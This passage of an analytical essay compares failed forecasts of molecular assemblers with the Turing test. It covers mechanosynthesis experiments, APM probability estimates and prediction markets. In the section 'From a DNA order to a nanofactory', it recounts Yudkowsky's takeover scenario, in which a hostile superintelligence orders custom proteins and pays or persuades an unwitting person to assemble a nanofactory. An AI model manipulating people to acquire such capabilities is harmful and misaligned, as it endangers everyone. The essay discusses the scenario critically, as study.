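Building in three dimensions has barely begun. CBN's four-carbon chain bonds to the silicon at both ends, so it stands only slightly above the surface. The silicon work digs down instead, and its most elaborate result is an L-shaped hole about ten atoms in size. So far the experimenters have only moved the tool straight in and straight back out. Blue and colleagues expect more complicated movements to give them more control, but a taller workpiece would be less stiff and leave the tool less room.

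MIT DMSE's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers aim an electron beam at atoms with a precision of a few trillionths of a metre and move whole columns of them inside a crystal. This could produce materials with unusual quantum properties, but it rearranges an existing crystal, so it doesn't solve the problem of building a new object from separate parts.

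The main bottleneck for manufacturing is running many tips in parallel. At one transfer a minute, finishing the billion-atom cube in a day would take about 350,000 instruments, each with its own vacuum chamber and cooling unless engineers could fit many tips into one. Automation can reduce the labour. The 2025 paper *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* describes software that arranges carbon monoxide molecules into patterns on a copper surface, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that moves individual molecules. But an automated tip still does one thing at a time. Going from a few tips to trillions would require shrinking the tools and the machinery that moves them to the nanoscale, and building such machinery is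 what people wanted an assembler for.

### The ladder and the Feynman Grand Prize

Nanoscale materials are an industry, and researchers have moved single atoms since 1989. They have also demonstrated mechanosynthesis, first with silicon in the 2000s and now with carbon. No one has yet built the two most advanced technologies, the assembler and the nanofactory.

CBN's apparatus can do some of what the 2015 Department of Energy workshop required. It has a supply of feedstock molecules, prepares each one by removing the iodine, moves it to a chosen atomic position and bonds it there. The experimenters can also change the pattern without changing the equipment. But the apparatus is too limited to be called an early assembler, because it can't make a complicated, defect-free product by repeating these steps, and the papers don't describe a machine that turns a design into a product on its own.

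The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group associated with Freitas and Merkle, says that the first known attempt to describe a full experimental route to a nanofactory appeared in 2025. Jones had asked supporters for a feasible plan of this kind in his last challenge. The plan is progress, but most of its steps will need experiments that nobody has done.

The Feynman Grand Prize sets a stricter test of progress than the words people use to describe it. Two entrepreneurs set up the prize through the Foresight Institute in 1996, and it pays $250,000 to the first team to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (Hal, 1996), a newsgroup post from that June, summarises the requirements. The arm has to fit inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and position itself to within 0.1 nanometres. The computing device has to add eight-bit numbers and fit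 inside a cube 50 nanometres wide. The team has to make 32 copies of each. Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes*, which names the 2025 winners of its smaller annual prizes, still lists the Grand Prize as unclaimed.

Each of the main laboratory routes meets part of the requirement for the arm. A scanning tunnelling microscope is accurate enough but is a large machine. The Munich DNA arm is about the right size and comes in many copies, but it is too floppy to point that accurately. The stiffness required isn't extreme. By the displacement formula, about 0.4 newtons per metre would keep the typical thermal error to 0.1 nanometres at room temperature, whereas the example arm that places single atoms has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. The rules, at least as Hal summarises them, don't require the arm to build anything, so a team could win the prize without having an assembler.

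## Could advanced AI bring molecular assembly forward?

Advanced AI could bring a molecular assembler much closer, if one can be built at all. In the most fully explained forecast, AI accounts for more than half of the chance of something like an assembler by 2040. AI has already made it far easier to design proteins, the first step on the route Drexler proposed in 1981. It has sped up experiments much less, and nobody knows how many an assembler would need.

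In 1995 Drexler expected the opposite, that nanocomputers would make AI possible. The idea was plausible. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, *Nanosystems* proposes computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second for each watt of power. Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, so if one instruction counts as one operation, a two-watt nanocomputer would match the brain's capacity. But ordinary silicon chips turned out to be good enough for language models, and people now mostly ask what AI could do for nanotechnology.

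### "Within a decade", on two conditions

In 2015 Open Philanthropy published a short assessment of APM, based mainly on conversations with Drexler, Jones, Marblestone, Moriarty and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. It found no scientific consensus on whether APM is feasible. Drexler and Phoenix thought that APM powerful enough to change society or pose serious risks might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. The other three expected it to take longer.

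The decade ended in 2025 without APM, but that doesn't refute the forecast, which was conditional on agreement about a route and on funding. Researchers never agreed on a route. Whether the field got enough money is harder to judge. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. Ben Snodin, a researcher who studied the prospects for nanotechnology, later guessed that well-directed work was receiving $10–100 million a year, mostly for scanning probe projects at Zyvex and CBN. If he was right, the field may have received the sum Jones mentioned, but most of it went to a route that Drexler, Jones and Marblestone all considered less promising.

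Drexler and Jones also disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about feasibility and about which route to take, whereas Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. How much AI can help depends partly on who is right. If the field lacks a plan that everyone finds convincing, an AI that produces a good one could make a big difference quickly. A better plan would help less if the science is hard because molecules keep behaving unexpectedly in the laboratory.

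The five also thought anyone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed APM in secret. Snodin agreed that there would probably be years of warning, but listed very capable AI among the main reasons there might not be.

### Snodin's 4–5%

Snodin's estimate, published in 2022, separates the chance of success with AI from the chance without it. He first defined three levels of APM:

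- **Core APM** is a system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Ribosomes already do this.
- **Complex APM** also has very stiff parts, works in a vacuum at high speed, and feeds larger and larger assembly systems. This is roughly the nanofactory of *Nanosystems*.
- **Consequential APM** is complex APM that makes a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods within three days.

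He gave complex APM about a 50% chance of being feasible at all, even for a very advanced civilisation, and consequential APM 5–25%. His dates are for a broader category that he called advanced nanotechnology. It includes any nanoscale machinery with abilities like those of consequential APM, even if it is softer or relies less on mechanical positioning. He gave this category a 20–70% chance of being feasible, with a median date of 2110 if it is.

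Manifold's *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* quotes Snodin as giving a 1–2% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 in the absence of transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The quotation is accurate, but it covers only the smaller part of his forecast. For the case where transformative AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

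16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is feasible) × 40% (it then arrives by 2040) ≈ 3%

The two cases add up to his overall figure of 4–5%, about two thirds of which depends on AI. He called these numbers "very made up and not stable".

Snodin's 16% now looks low. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was October 2032. General AI isn't the same as transformative AI, but someone who takes that date seriously might reasonably use 70% instead. That change alone raises the product to 14%, so the forecast for nanotechnology can triple without any new results in nanotechnology. The 40% should probably rise too, because an AI that arrives in 2032 has more time to work before 2040 than one that arrives in 2038.

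Snodin's estimate for the case without transformative AI is harder to defend. He thought researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that rate, the rest would take more than 300 years, so even his median of 2110 assumes progress will speed up a lot. One critic put the chance of success by 2040 without such AI below 1 in 10,000, because it would take several breakthroughs in a row within about three generations of graduate students. Snodin replied that it's hard to be 99.99% sure of anything, since an assumption nobody has noticed may be wrong. This is a fair reason to reject 1 in 10,000, but it does little to support 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000.

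### Thirteen traders

The prediction sites give much higher numbers. Manifold's *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41% in May 2026. Its markets on core APM include the one that quotes Snodin and *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, which has an earlier deadline. The closest questions on Metaculus are *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* and *When will the first medical treatment based on nanorobots happen?* (2023).

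| Question | Date of reading | Forecast | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, core APM before 2030 | November 2025 | 14% | 16 |
| Manifold, core APM before 2040 | March 2025 | 59% | 3 |
| Manifold, complex APM before 2040 | May 2026 | 41% | 13 |
| Metaculus, molecular nanotechnology proven feasible by 2030 | December 2024 | 24% | 19 |
| the same, by 2040 | December 2024 | 56% | 19 |
| the same, by 2050 | December 2024 | 77% | 19 |
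| Metaculus, first medical treatment based on nanorobots | December 2024 | median June 2034 | 10 |

The 41% is difficult to reconcile with Snodin's view of feasibility. If complex APM has only a 50% chance of being possible, a 41% chance of having it before 2040 implies about an 82% chance that somebody builds it by then, assuming it's possible. A trader could believe this only if they expected extremely capable AI soon and thought it would solve the problem within a few years.

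A simpler explanation is that very few people have traded, and they used play money. One enthusiast can move the price a long way in a market with 13 traders, and even more easily in one with three. The only comment on the 41% question is from a sceptic, who pointed out that the chip maker TSMC has spent enormous sums on working at smaller and smaller scales, and that extending Moore's law doesn't get anywhere close by 2040.

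The resolution criteria are also looser than they first appear. For complex APM, 99.9% of a product's atomic structure has to match the design, so one atom in a thousand can be wrong. The system has to make a kilogram a day but can weigh 100 kilograms, so it can be about 33 times less productive for its weight than Snodin's consequential APM. The criteria still require stiff machines working in a vacuum at a million operations a second. But one of the examples is a system that builds protein structures for delivering drugs, so a generous judge might accept some advanced biotechnology.

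The criteria for core APM include two accuracy standards that don't match. The machine must form the intended bonds 99.99% of the time, or about 100 failures per million, but the product must have fewer than one misplaced atom per million. A machine that barely met the first standard would have to repair or throw away most of its mistakes to meet the second. CBN's 93% success rate for placing carbon on a prepared site is far below both.

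Core APM could also include things few people would call an assembler. In late 2025, forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 36% chance that by 2030 scientists would assemble a ribosome entirely from synthetic proteins and RNA. On a broad reading, this would be an artificial machine that builds precise products from small molecules, but it would be a copy of one found in every cell. Medical nanorobots raise the same problem, because a DNA device that opens at a tumour might count as one.

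A less optimistic essay on Metaculus, *When will we see real nanotechnology*, says that no serious researchers are pursuing nanorobots with every part in an exact position, and that such machines may be fundamentally impossible. It argues that biology works because cells tolerate errors, so useful nanosystems will probably have to tolerate them too. The claim about researchers is too strong now that CBN is placing carbon atoms, though CBN isn't building robots.

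### From a DNA order to a nanofactory

The boldest version of the case for AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could wipe out humanity. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he describes how a hostile superintelligent AI might get hold of nanotechnology:

1. It gains access to the internet and designs a set of proteins.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order.
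3. It pays or persuades somebody who doesn't know what they are doing to mix the proteins in a beaker.
4. The proteins come together as a first-stage nanofactory, which builds the more advanced machinery.

Yudkowsky means this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, not a prediction of the exact steps. He says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

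*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument at greater length. It starts, as Drexler did, from the example of ribosomes. It then argues that evolution hasn't done better because it can only keep changes that are useful straight away. Half of a molecular arm is useless, so evolution is unlikely to produce a whole one even if the design is fairly simple. Evolution also favours proteins, which mostly hold their shape through weak forces, because a small mutation in a loosely held molecule is more likely to produce something new that works. An engineer can use stronger materials and change many parts at once.

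The supplement cites a calculation by Freitas to illustrate how far biology may be from physical limits. He designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire-like pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a natural one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might not work, but they don't think this matters much, because engineers need only one design that does.

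This is a good argument that better molecular machines than ours are possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how long it would take to find one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the task is "mostly" a cognitive challenge and that testing needn't take very long, especially for an AI that thinks at least 10,000 times faster than a person. They call this their best guess and say their book's argument doesn't depend on it. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrongly guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and that guess didn't depend on a superintelligence being built first.

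In April 2025, the ten traders in Manifold's market *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* gave about a 60% chance that the first Drexlerian assembler would follow within a year of such an AI, and a 30% chance that it would take more than two years. But 51 of those 60 percentage points were on a single option, 181 to 365 days, which looks more like one person's bet than a considered distribution. The 1.5% the traders gave to "Other", the option that wins if an assembler is impossible or comes before the AI, is too low even for someone who thinks Smalley was completely wrong.

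Drexler now makes a more modest claim. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that protein design blocked his original route for forty years and that AI has removed the obstacle. He still expects a long chain of developments, from whole systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices, and gives no date. He thinks design will be the bottleneck throughout, so AI will "set the pace".

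### The trouble with diamond

Yudkowsky's first-stage nanofactory then builds what he calls "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. He apparently coined the phrase in 2021. Two years later, a computational physicist looked for the research behind it and found the Nanofactory Collaboration, which had planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

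Most of the group's work was theoretical. In one study, Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. When germanium atoms held the pair, the tool left it on the surface in one simulated attempt out of five. With silicon atoms, the tool failed every time, because pulling the carbon back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. They also found that two tools would stick together if their tips met. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tool worked every time, which the physicist found hard to believe.

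The only experimental team, Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months trying to image a diamond surface and got a few blurry pictures. On silicon, an experimenter can often repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They switched from diamond to silicon and had much more success. The physicist concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

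Part of this is now out of date, because CBN has placed pairs of carbon atoms hundreds of times, which looked too hard in 2023. It did so on silicon and at 4 K, however. The experiments give both sides some support. CBN got round the problem of bad tips by turning the microscope around, an idea that a faster thinker might have had decades earlier. But Moriarty's team learned how awkward diamond is by working with it for ten months, after years of simulations had failed to reveal the difficulty.

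### How much can an AI work out without experiments?

If an AI could simulate molecules perfectly, it could do nearly all of its testing on a computer. Physicists know the equations, but solving them accurately takes an enormous amount of computing time. With one of the standard high-accuracy methods, that time grows roughly with the seventh power of the number of atoms. Simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten million times as long, and a computer a thousand times faster can handle a molecule only about 2.7 times as large in the same time.

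An AI wouldn't need to simulate everything with perfect accuracy. Engineers design bridges without simulating each atom, and Drexler says that ordinary molecular dynamics software can easily model his proposed machinery. That is plausible for stiff bearings and gears, but less so for the reactions at the tool's tip, where CBN's calculations couldn't reliably predict which of two bonds would break.

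AlphaFold also avoided solving the equations, and an AI might do the same for mechanosynthesis. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades, and nobody has a comparable collection of mechanosynthesis results. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that most of what an AI would need to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it couldn't get the data from unrelated experiments. If so, the first attempt in Yudkowsky's beaker scenario would probably fail, and the AI would have to look at the result, change the proteins and order more. The essay doesn't deny that an AI would eventually succeed.

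Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments take time. Their If Anyone Builds It article *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is a large saving but not a tenfold one. They argue that a smarter mind would also spend less time on experiments, because it would learn more from each one and run more of them at once.

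Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assembler would take people 60 years, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would save almost all of the thinking time but none of the waiting. If it also needed a third as many experiments and ran three times as many in parallel, the wait would fall from 30 years to a little over three. If both factors were ten instead of three, it would fall to about four months. Thinking even faster would hardly help, because almost all the remaining time is spent on experiments. The disagreement is about how many experiments the AI would need and how many it could run in parallel, and nobody has measured either for this kind of work.

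Running more experiments at once takes equipment. The physicist who investigated diamondoid bacteria thought building a suitable automated laboratory would take more than a few years, since people would have to order the parts, install them and keep them running. A defender of Yudkowsky's argument answered that a million superintelligent AIs with a cooperative country working for them could build one in a year or two, and gave them about a 50% chance of inventing some very powerful nanofactory within a few years. Both admitted that they were guessing.

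*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research group Epoch AI, proposes making better forecasts by choosing a specific technology, fixing some assumptions about the AI (how many copies there are, how fast they run, what equipment they control), and then estimating how long the AI would take to develop the technology. Epoch says almost nobody is doing this. An assembler would be an unusually good candidate because *Nanosystems* describes the goal in detail and CBN's papers now give real success rates for some of the first reactions.

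### What AI has sped up so far

Protein design is the clearest success, and it has made Drexler's original route look better than it has for decades. Manifold's traders seem to agree. In December 2025, their market *How will the first artificial molecular assembler be constructed?* stood at 45% for methods based on protein or DNA and only 6% for scanning probes, though this was before CBN reported its carbon results.

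AI has also taken over some routine microscope work, such as moving molecules into place and, in early trials, reconditioning worn tips. This saves experimenters many hours, but someone still has to prepare the sample and cool the instrument.

The main difficulty with proteins has moved from designing them to assembling them, the problem ARIA's programme is meant to solve. Drexler could fairly call assembly another design problem, since the proteins' shapes determine how they fit together. But if AI already determined how fast the work progresses, the hardest part should be getting easier about as fast as AI improves. That has happened for the shapes of single proteins, where AI had decades of measurements to learn from, but there is little sign of it yet for machines made of many parts.

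## Why did the two sets of forecasts fare so differently?

The two records differ mainly because a machine has passed a short Turing test and nobody has built a molecular assembler. The people who forecast the Turing test don't seem to have been more skilled, since most missed by more than a decade. It is therefore more useful to ask why one technology arrived and the other didn't. Plausible explanations include money, the speed of experiments and the wording of the goals, but the evidence for most of them is thin.

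### The score

The table uses 2025 as the year of the first pass because Jones and Bergen that year described their result as the first evidence of any system passing a standard three-party test. Errors for assembler forecasts are measured to the end of 2026, assuming nobody builds an assembler in the next few months. "Too early" means the forecast date came before the event. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the error is measured from the end of the range nearest the outcome.

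| Forecast | Made | Date given | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Turing test** | | | | |
| Turing, paper | 1950 | about 2000 | short test passed in 2025 | 25 years too early |
| Turing, BBC discussion | 1952 | 2052 or later | as above | at least 27 years too late |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | as above | 4 years too late |
| BT timeline | 2005 | 2006–2010 | as above | 15 years too early |
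| AGI-09 survey, median | 2009 | 2040 | as above | 15 years too late |
| **Molecular assembler** | | | | |
| Drexler, as usually paraphrased | 1986 | about 2016 | none | at least 10 years too early |
| Drexler, interview | 1992 | 2007 | none | at least 19 |
| Drexler, planning advice | 1994 | 2004–2014 | none | at least 12 |
| Smalley, *Wired* | 1995 | 2000 | none | at least 26 |
| Birge, *Wired* | 1995 | 2005 | none | at least 21 |
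| Hall, *Wired* | 1995 | 2010 | none | at least 16 |
| Drexler, *Wired* | 1995 | 2015 | none | at least 11 |
| Brenner, *Wired* | 1995 | 2025 | none | at least 1 |
| Freitas and Merkle | 2004 | 2014–2024 | none | at least 2 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2025 | none | at least 1 |
| Burke | 2013 | 2040 | none | still open |

The first error listed for Turing falls to 14 years if Eugene Goostman's disputed 2014 result counts as a pass. Kurzweil wouldn't accept the near miss in his row of the table, because his 2029 date was for a much longer test.

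Until recently the two sets of forecasts looked much the same. At the end of 2013, Turing's date for the Turing test was 13 years in the past and BT's was 3. For the assembler, Smalley's date was 13 years in the past, Birge's was 8 and Hall's was 3. Anyone scoring the forecasts then would have concluded that forecasters in both fields tended to name dates that were too early.

The assembler forecasts weren't unusually bad for their length, either. BT's editors allowed at most five years for something that took 20, four times as long. The *Wired* panel's dates were on average 16 years away, and 31 years have passed so far, nearly twice as long.

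The AGI-09 error looks smaller once the respondents' uncertainty comes into it. Their medians gave a 10% chance of a pass by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. Drawing a straight line between those points gives this chance of a pass by 2025:

10% + (2025 − 2020) / (2040 − 2020) × (50% − 10%) = 20%

The pass therefore came at about the 20th percentile of their forecast. If their probabilities were well judged, an event should come that early about one time in five, so the timing is mildly surprising but doesn't refute the forecast. The straight line is only an approximation, and the medians combine separate answers from 21 people, so they may not match any one respondent's view.

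The *Wired* panelists gave single years, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. Subtracting each date from 2026 gives errors of at least 26, 21, 16, 11 and 1 years, with a mean of 15. All five errors will grow by a year for each year without an assembler. But they are not five independent failures, because the panelists were all forecasting the same event.

The Turing score changes a lot if only a long adversarial test counts. Turing's 2000 and BT's 2010 become at least 26 and 16 years too early, and the other three forecasts can't be scored yet, because nobody has reported a pass and their dates haven't arrived. By the same interpolation, the AGI-09 medians gave a 22% chance of a pass by 2026, so the lack of one shouldn't surprise the respondents. As with the assembler forecasts, every date that has arrived was wrong. This scoring is fair to Kurzweil, and perhaps to the AGI-09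 respondents, some of whom were told to imagine a one-hour test, but it would be unfair to Turing, who specified five minutes.

A looser definition would also improve the assembler forecasters' scores. If the CBN apparatus that placed carbon atoms in 2026 counted as a crude assembler, Brenner's and Kurzweil's dates would be off by only a year. That definition would be too generous, but the score for each milestone depends on how strictly the milestone is defined.

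### Were the AI forecasters any better?

The best-known study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), suggests that the forecasts were poor. It examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of those classed as expert (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The study found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

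Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the pair thought a spreadsheet column showed whether each forecaster was an expert. It actually recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

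Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background. The share that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions put it more than 75 years away. The data are sparse, but they suggest that background does matter and that enthusiasts, at least, tend to predict AI in about 20 years.

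Most assembler forecasts also gave dates 10 to 22 years ahead, so the habit of predicting success within a couple of decades can't explain why the two records diverged. If forecasters in two fields both tend to say "about 20 years", those in the field that succeeds first will seem better, even if nobody in either field knew anything useful about the date.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had the same pattern of waiting times as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the failed group couldn't include predictions for dates after 2012, such as one made in 1970 for the year 2100. The assembler table has this problem too, and it leaves out people who thought an assembler was impossible or centuries away. Including them would make the assembler record look better.

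Kurzweil is a useful comparison because he forecast both milestones from exponential trends. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools for fighting poverty and disease and cleaning up the environment. His Turing date now looks much better than his assembler dates, and differences in skill or optimism between forecasters can't explain that.

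Kurzweil's wider record doesn't justify much trust in either date. Volunteers checked predictions from his 1999 book. He did fairly well on the ones for 2009, about half of which were right, but *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) found the later ones considerably worse. By Slashdot's account, the volunteers rated 12% of the 2019 predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on 10%. Several of the failed predictions involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to make a caller seem physically present. The Turing date is one success in a long list of predictions, many of which failed, so it doesn't by itself prove his foresight.

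Vague wording makes even these percentages uncertain. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes how hard it is to score Kurzweil's predictions, and a comment in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that charitable readers tend to judge a vague prediction basically true when others don't. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be correct, would have given him only 10–20% for 2009. BT's "indistinguishable from people" and Drexler's "remarkable results" are just as open to interpretation.

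### What surveys can measure

Large surveys avoid the problem of selecting famous forecasters, but their answers are still unstable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. In the six years before that, the date had moved by only one year.

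The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. Respondents who were asked for the year by which they would give the event a 50% chance gave a combined answer 17 years away. Those who were asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a wait of 34 years. This 17-year difference is larger than the AGI-09 group's 15-year error on the short Turing test, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions about expertise from that error.

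Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, analysed 164 completed surveys from three AI conferences. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with more confidence, than people at the two general ones. The AGI-09 respondents had also attended a conference on human-level AI, yet their median was 15 years too late for the short test. Enthusiasts dominated the assembler forecasts as well, but those forecasts were too early.

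Recent evidence also suggests that experts can be too cautious about AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveyed a panel of AI experts about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and it had found similar errors on three older benchmarks.

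GPT-5.2 solved five problems, but the test had only 15, so the result is less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks. A model able to solve 14% of such problems on average would get at least five right about 5% of the time. The top four earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. The experts were clearly wrong about the best score, but the test is too small to measure how far they misjudged the underlying ability.

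Another group did better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 volunteers forecast scores on five AI benchmarks for the end of 2025. Their median was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and for a test of machine-learning research (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). It was 7 points too high on a programming test, 13 points too low on computer use and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. Most of the volunteers were junior AI professionals, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, so accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead is little help in deciding whose forecasts about 2040 to trust.

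### Money and things to sell

An assembler may be much harder to build than a convincing chatbot, or may not be possible in the form that Drexler imagined. If so, the other explanations matter less. They are also hard to test, because there are only two milestones to compare and at least five differences between them, some of which may not have affected the outcomes.

The clearest evidence concerns money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, shortly before GPT-4.5's result. A year later, together with xAI, they had $30.4 billion, almost twice the $16 billion the volunteers had forecast, though that growth came too late to help GPT-4.5. By Snodin's rough guess, well-directed research towards an assembler was receiving perhaps $10–100 million a year. Revenue isn't research spending, but the 2024 figure is 64 times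 the top of Snodin's range.

AI companies also had something to sell at each stage. A model that writes passable emails is worth paying for even if any judge could recognise it as a machine. The income funds a better model, which can turn out to be good at imitating people, so nobody had to finance passing the Turing test separately.

Drexler expected assembler research to pay for itself in the same way, beginning with instruments such as a molecular DNA reader. But each early product would have had to compete with established chemistry, biotechnology or chip-making. An investor might also have had to wait ten or twenty years for a general-purpose assembler. The first assemblers would be most useful for making better assemblers, so the company that paid for them might not be the one that profited. This explanation of why private investors stayed away is plausible, but nobody has tested it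 against their actual decisions.

The AGI-09 respondents would have disagreed that money made the difference. AI Impacts reports that they moved their dates by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion in funding. They may have underestimated how much computing power and data the money could buy, which would help explain why their median was too late. But people also paid for language models because the models already worked well. Money probably sped up the last stage a great deal, but there is much less reason to think it produced the original breakthrough.

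### A trend to extrapolate

AI forecasters had a measurable trend to work from. By 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues could show their respondents a graph in which the computing used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for about six years. Nobody could draw a similar graph for assemblers, so Drexler had to use the trend in transistor sizes for his 1993 forecast.

There is good evidence that having a trend to extrapolate helps people make short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's volunteers were most accurate on benchmarks, where they had earlier scores to work from. Many of those who went wrong on cybersecurity hadn't extrapolated from earlier scores. Epoch AI thinks poor data partly explains why the volunteers did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks.

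A trend is much less help in predicting a date decades away. Turing estimated that the imitation game needed 125 megabytes of storage, and computers had that well before 2000, but no program could play the game properly. Armstrong and Sotala explain such failures by distinguishing "grind", steady work that people can schedule, from insight, which they can't. A forecast based on faster computers is valid only if AI needs no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't show this. The trend in computing became a good guide only after researchers found a method that kept improving as they gave it more computing power.

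Breaking a problem into parts is also supposed to improve forecasts, and Armstrong and Sotala recommend it. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous AI predictions in *Errors, Insights, and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions* and concluded that models generally do better than expert judgement. But Drexler divided the work into steps for his 1992 forecast, and his date was still at least 19 years too early. His steps depended on discoveries that nobody had made, so adding up their durations couldn't produce a reliable total.

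A measurable trend therefore explains why some recent AI forecasts are accurate, but not why a machine passed the Turing test. The trend also did little to make the older forecasts of a pass more accurate.

### Fast and slow experiments

AI researchers can copy a program, change it and run both versions at once. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, Jones and Bergen could run their experiment again with GPT-5. Mechanosynthesis is much slower, although Drexler had expected an experimenter to see what went wrong and try again the next day. Moriarty's team spent ten months on a few blurry images of diamond, and CBN needs a fresh tool for every transfer.

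There is evidence that assembler experiments have been slow, and slower than one influential forecaster expected. Armstrong and Sotala summarise studies in which experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Slow experiments delay that feedback, so they make forecasts worse as well as slowing progress.

But people have been able to test chatbots quickly since the 1960s, and decades of Loebner contests didn't produce one that could pass the Turing test. Fast experiments seem to help once researchers have a method worth refining. Even with faster experiments, researchers might not have built an assembler by now, because the known reactions could still have been too few or too unreliable.

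### Where the nanotechnology money went

Supporters of assemblers often blame politics. The Foresight Institute says Drexler's vision helped launch the multibillion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative. In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that people might abuse the technology. According to the institute, Smalley, by then the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, feared that such worries would threaten government funding and turned against the idea of assemblers.

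Independent sources confirm part of this story. Keiper's *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) described the "strange dual meaning" that the word "nanotechnology" had acquired. Mainstream work on small structures was already attracting money and talent before Joy's article. In 1999 MIT Technology Review reported that Smalley was directing a new $33 million centre for nanoscale science at Rice University. The same year, the magazine's *Moses of the Nanoworld* asked whether fast-moving nanoscience would leave Drexler behind, even as his conference drew prominent scientists.

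The claim about Smalley's motives is weaker. He had already raised his "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections in 1997, three years before Joy's article, so fear for the initiative's budget can't be the only reason for his opposition. The Foresight Institute also sided with Drexler in the dispute.

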